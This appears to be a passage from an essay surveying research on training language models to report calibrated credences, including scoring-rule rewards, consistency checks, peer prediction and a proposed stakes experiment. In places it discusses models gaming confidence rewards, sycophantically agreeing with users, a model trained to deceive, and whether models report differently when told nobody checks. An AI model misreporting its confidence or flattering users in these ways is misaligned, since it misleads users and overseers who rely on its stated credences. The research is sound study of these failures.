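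Small losses are hard to learn from because random variation in the reward obscures them. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model could state 70% or 80%. Under RLCR, stating 80% instead of 70% raises the reward by 0.05 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.15 when it is wrong, which lowers it by 0.01 on average. If training compares the two credences on the same answers, it takes about 340 answers before the average difference is twice its standard error. If it compares them on different answers, so that one may be right and the other wrong, it takes about 38,000.

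*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports a problem of this kind with long answers that make many claims. Two sampled answers differ mainly in what they claim, so the difference in their rewards is a poor measure of which has better credences. The paper calls this signal weak and brittle. Its solution is to train the model to prefer the better calibrated of two answers that differ only in their credences.

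Holding the answer fixed, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, should also reduce the noise. But Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and applied the Brier penalty only to its analysis and credence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

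A model trained on a reward that is safe from gaming can still lose accuracy. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards averages the confidence targets evenly, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the credence approaches 1. On the easiest of the difficult mathematics problems, the model trained on it was right 33% of the time, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for the plain right-or-wrong reward. The theory doesn't explain this loss, so it presumably comes from the training process.

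The closest comparison of the Brier and logarithmic rules is Damani and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, where neither rule led to gaming. The model trained with the Brier rule answered 62.1% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.03, and the one trained with the logarithmic rule answered 59.5% correctly, with an error of 0.07. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points. On unfamiliar questions, both models had a calibration error of 0.21. For a developer training a model to state credences in its own answers, the Brier rule's main advantage is that a bonus of 1 for a correct answer is enough to make it safe from gaming.

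## Do trained credences carry over to questions nobody checks?

A developer can score a model on the redwood question only if somebody counts the trees. The count settles the question, even though it still has no practical stakes. But nobody will ever count the trees in most forests, and it is too late to count the blades of grass that were in the parks of Belarus on an evening in 2011.

Checking a random sample is enough to test and score a model's credences about uncounted forests. Suppose a model gives credences about the number of trees in 10,000 forests, and the developer then counts the trees in 100 of them, chosen at random. The model's calibration on those 100 is good evidence of its calibration on the other 9,900, because the two groups differ only by chance. For scoring, if the developer checks each answer with a probability of 1% and multiplies the penalty by 100, every report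 has the same expected penalty as it would if the developer checked every answer.

She can't take a sample of answers to questions like the one about grass. To trust the model's credence on such a question, she has to rely on its record with other kinds of question, or on tests that don't need the answer.

### From news questions to exam questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 forecasting questions with short answers, mostly names and places. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They tested it on later news and on three benchmarks that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) and MMLU-Pro (a broader exam). Calibration improved on all three, so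 the effect of the training wasn't limited to news.

The reward was RLCR's plus an extra point for a right answer. Under RLCR's reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a credence near 0 about 40% of the time. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the reward barely favored attempting one. The extra point raises this to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

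Transfer between question formats was less reliable. In a smaller experiment, training only on short-answer questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with short answers. Whether a forest has an even number of trees is a yes-or-no question, so a model's good record on short answers such as names and places may not be much evidence of how well it handles that question.

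Most later studies test only forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on events that had already happened, which halved its calibration error on other future events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that calibration error on forecasts fell by 30–40% for a model that learned to search for evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several proper rules as training rewards. On 965 new forecasting questions, every trained version had a lower Brier penalty and calibration error than the original model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody has tested Chandak and colleagues' model with real money or in expert tournaments.

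*CALIBER* (2026) similarly found that training on mathematics improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but it treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change from the training questions that needs separate interpretation. RLCR also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, though it was still not good.

The studies show that calibration can transfer from one kind of question to another, but all of the test questions have answer keys. Questions that people manage to settle may differ systematically from those they don't, so calibration may not transfer to unsettled questions.

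### Questions that were open when the model answered

One test that comes closer to unsettled questions uses problems nobody has solved yet. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and compared its stated chances of resolving them with its results. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier penalty was 0.351, while an estimate of 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.09.

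The expected calibration error was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between the two averages, so the model must have been overconfident in practically every bin. However, these credences were about the model's own success. It might have been better calibrated about whether the conjectures were true.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found underconfidence instead on questions it classifies as unknowable. Models tended to state 25%, the benchmark's level for "I don't know", even though they were right far more often than that. A developer therefore can't fix credences on difficult questions by lowering them all.

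### Checking credences against each other

We can detect some errors in a model's credences without knowing the true answer. Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives a credence of 0.7 that the number of redwoods is even and 0.5 that it is odd. These credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If the model is willing to bet at these odds, a trader can sell it a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the number is even and a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it is odd. The trader collects $1.20 and owes $1 either way, so he can settle the bets without anyone counting the trees.

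Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by a trader's guaranteed profit in a market based on the logarithmic rule. The trader replaces the model's credences with coherent ones and earns the resulting reduction in the total penalty, in dollars. Here his best choice is 0.604 for even and 0.396 for odd:

| Credences in even and odd | Total penalty if even | Total penalty if odd |
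|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.050 | 1.897 |
| 0.604 and 0.396 | 1.007 | 1.854 |

He makes 4.3 cents whichever answer is correct, so we can tell that the original credences were flawed without knowing the answer. This is a practical version of the accuracy-first argument for coherence.

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks of this kind and count a failure when the profit reaches one cent, which is roughly the profit from credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. More recent examples come from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbass than of controlling at least 70%, which is inconsistent because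 the first implies the second.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A model that always outputs 50% passes several, including negation. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, results on one check of conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier penalty at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The correlations for the negation check were 0.60 and −0.36. When they replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's corrected ones, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more accurate.

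Accuracy can also improve while consistency gets worse. Chandak and colleagues ran the same checks on questions about events up to 2028. After training, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15% across all ten checks (this figure is from their detailed results; their main text gives 44%), but it rose by 46% on the negation check. A trader offering bets on "even" and "odd" might therefore have done better against the trained model than against the original.

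### Scoring answers against other answers

Another approach uses other people's answers in place of the missing truth. Suppose we ask many people whether Muir Woods had more than 10,000 redwoods in 1850, a question nobody will ever settle. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each person has a private hint that is right 80% of the time. Someone whose hint is yes should assign probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to another person's hint also being yes.

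Nolan Miller and colleagues introduced peer prediction in 2005. The grader treats an answer of "yes" as a credence of 0.68 that some other person will say yes, and an answer of "no" as a credence of 0.32. She then applies a strictly proper rule, using the other person's answer as the outcome. If everyone else is honest, someone whose hint suggests yes has an expected Brier penalty of 0.22 for saying yes and 0.35 for saying no, so their best answer is the honest one.

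But if everyone says yes regardless of their hints, each person's penalty is only 0.10, so agreeing on an uninformative answer is penalized less than honesty. The grader also has to know the probabilities behind the 0.68, which she often won't.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes the second problem by asking people to predict how others will answer. It works in four steps:

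1. Each person gives an answer and predicts the share of people who will give each answer.
2. The grader works out the actual shares and the geometric mean of the predicted shares.
3. Each answer earns ln(actual share ÷ mean predicted share), so an answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.
4. Each prediction gets a logarithmic penalty for differing from the actual shares.

Suppose the forest has more than 10,000 redwoods. In a large honest group, 80% say yes. People with yes hints predict that 68% will say yes and the others predict 32%, so the geometric mean is 58.5%. Answering yes then scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.31. For no, the actual share is 20% and the mean prediction is 37.2%, so the score is −0.62. If the forest had fewer trees, the two scores would swap. Someone with a yes hint thinks the first case is 80% likely, so she expects to score 0.13 for saying yes and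 −0.43 for saying no.

If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and the answer scores ln 1 = 0, less than the 0.13 for an honest answer. However, honest people also lose 0.13 on average because their predictions are imperfect. When the grader weights the two parts equally, honesty and unanimity therefore both have an expected total of zero, so unanimity no longer has an advantage. A group in which everyone says the opposite of what they believe also scores as well as an honest one.

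Neither method helps with the question of whether the number of redwoods is even. Nobody has any evidence about that, so we learn nothing about one person's answer from another's.

### Peer scoring for language models

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to make a model less likely to agree with whatever a user says. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one small model and treated them as if they came from 64 people. Each response also included a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". With training, the share of answers the model changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward never used the correct answers.

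In two other training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Once all 64 responses agree, they get the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. One of these runs did not reward predictions, which suggests that this reward matters.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a second model, the "expert", predict someone else's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the expert's probability for the other person's answer from 20% to 40%, the first answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it with these scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest scores if everyone shares the same prior probabilities, and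 approximately an equilibrium in large, varied groups that don't. The proofs don't cover participants who collude.

Both studies measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so we are again extrapolating when we apply their results to questions without them. Copies of a model may also share a mistake from their training text, which comparing the copies won't reveal. Neither method scores the 70% in "70% likely to be even", and the percentage in the truth serum is a prediction of what others will say.

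### Does a model have a credence to report?

If a stated credence isn't connected to anything else in the model, a good record on checked questions gives less reason to trust it elsewhere. Keeling and Street argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual experiments may not measure them correctly.

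Interpretationists have a less demanding view. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder apply this idea to kidney disease screening, a hidden-role game and predicting social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions, and tried to explain all the answers with one number. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers.

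The study also makes it harder to say which credence is the model's own. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability. About half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. The credence may therefore belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models express in words with the probabilities they assign to tokens. The two were sometimes correlated, but models could still be systematically overconfident in words, and a change in the prompt's tone could raise stated confidence without making it more informative. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found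 a correlation of only 0.126 between confidence stated in two different formats. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the same reasoning got different confidence ratings in different contexts.

We could instead ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. Mytsyk and colleagues treat these frequencies, measured without pressure from a user, as the model's belief. But the frequencies can differ from the model's credences. A model with a credence of 0.7 in "even" will answer "even" every time if it always gives its best answer.

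In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on predictions. Qwen 3 Max Thinking generally made large bets on easy questions and tiny ones when it was unsure, but in one round it bet the minimum on everything. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether stated probabilities contain all the information that models use to diagnose patients. They often didn't, but the shortfall was small for the strongest models.

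The evidence supports treating a capable model's stated credence of 70% as a noisy measurement of something that also guides its choices, but not relying on one answer to one wording of the question, especially when nobody can check the answer.

### Telling the model what depends on its answer

Under a strictly proper rule, an honest credence should stay the same when the stakes change. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes described in prompts to ten models, which could answer each question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With the largest penalty, a model should answer only if its credence is above 99%.

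Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for wrong answers, but neither did the decision to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% when penalties were high, yet it rarely abstained. It would have lost far fewer points by abstaining whenever its stated confidence was too low to justify answering.

Newer models may respond better to described stakes. Smolin and Wilder told models to act once a probability reached a threshold between 5% and 33%, or described costs or bets that implied the same thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions were close to those thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same choice was presented as a bet.

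The steady confidence in Wang and colleagues' experiment could mean either that the models reported honestly or that they ignored the penalties. Every condition also had stakes, since a right answer always earned a point. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling models that nothing depends on an answer changes their credences.

Such an experiment would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the model can't look up, such as unpublished tree counts from many forests. They could ask each question in separate conversations under several descriptions:

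- Nobody will check or use the answer.
- Somebody will check it, but nobody will use it.
- Somebody will use it to make a decision.
- The model will get a Brier penalty.
- The model will get an absolute-distance penalty.

The last description is the most informative. A model that has a credence of 0.7 and tries to minimize the described penalty should report 1 under absolute distance and 0.7 under the Brier rule. An honest model should report 0.7 in both cases, as should one that ignores the description. The researchers could distinguish these last two by separately asking which report would have the lowest expected penalty.

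The researchers would also need several wordings of each description, because wording alone can change stated confidence. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across questions, 400 questions would give a standard error of one point for the average difference. They should compare Brier penalties as well as average credences, since exaggerating upward on some questions and downward on others could leave the average unchanged.

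A model might not believe that nobody will check its answer, and in this experiment it would be right not to.
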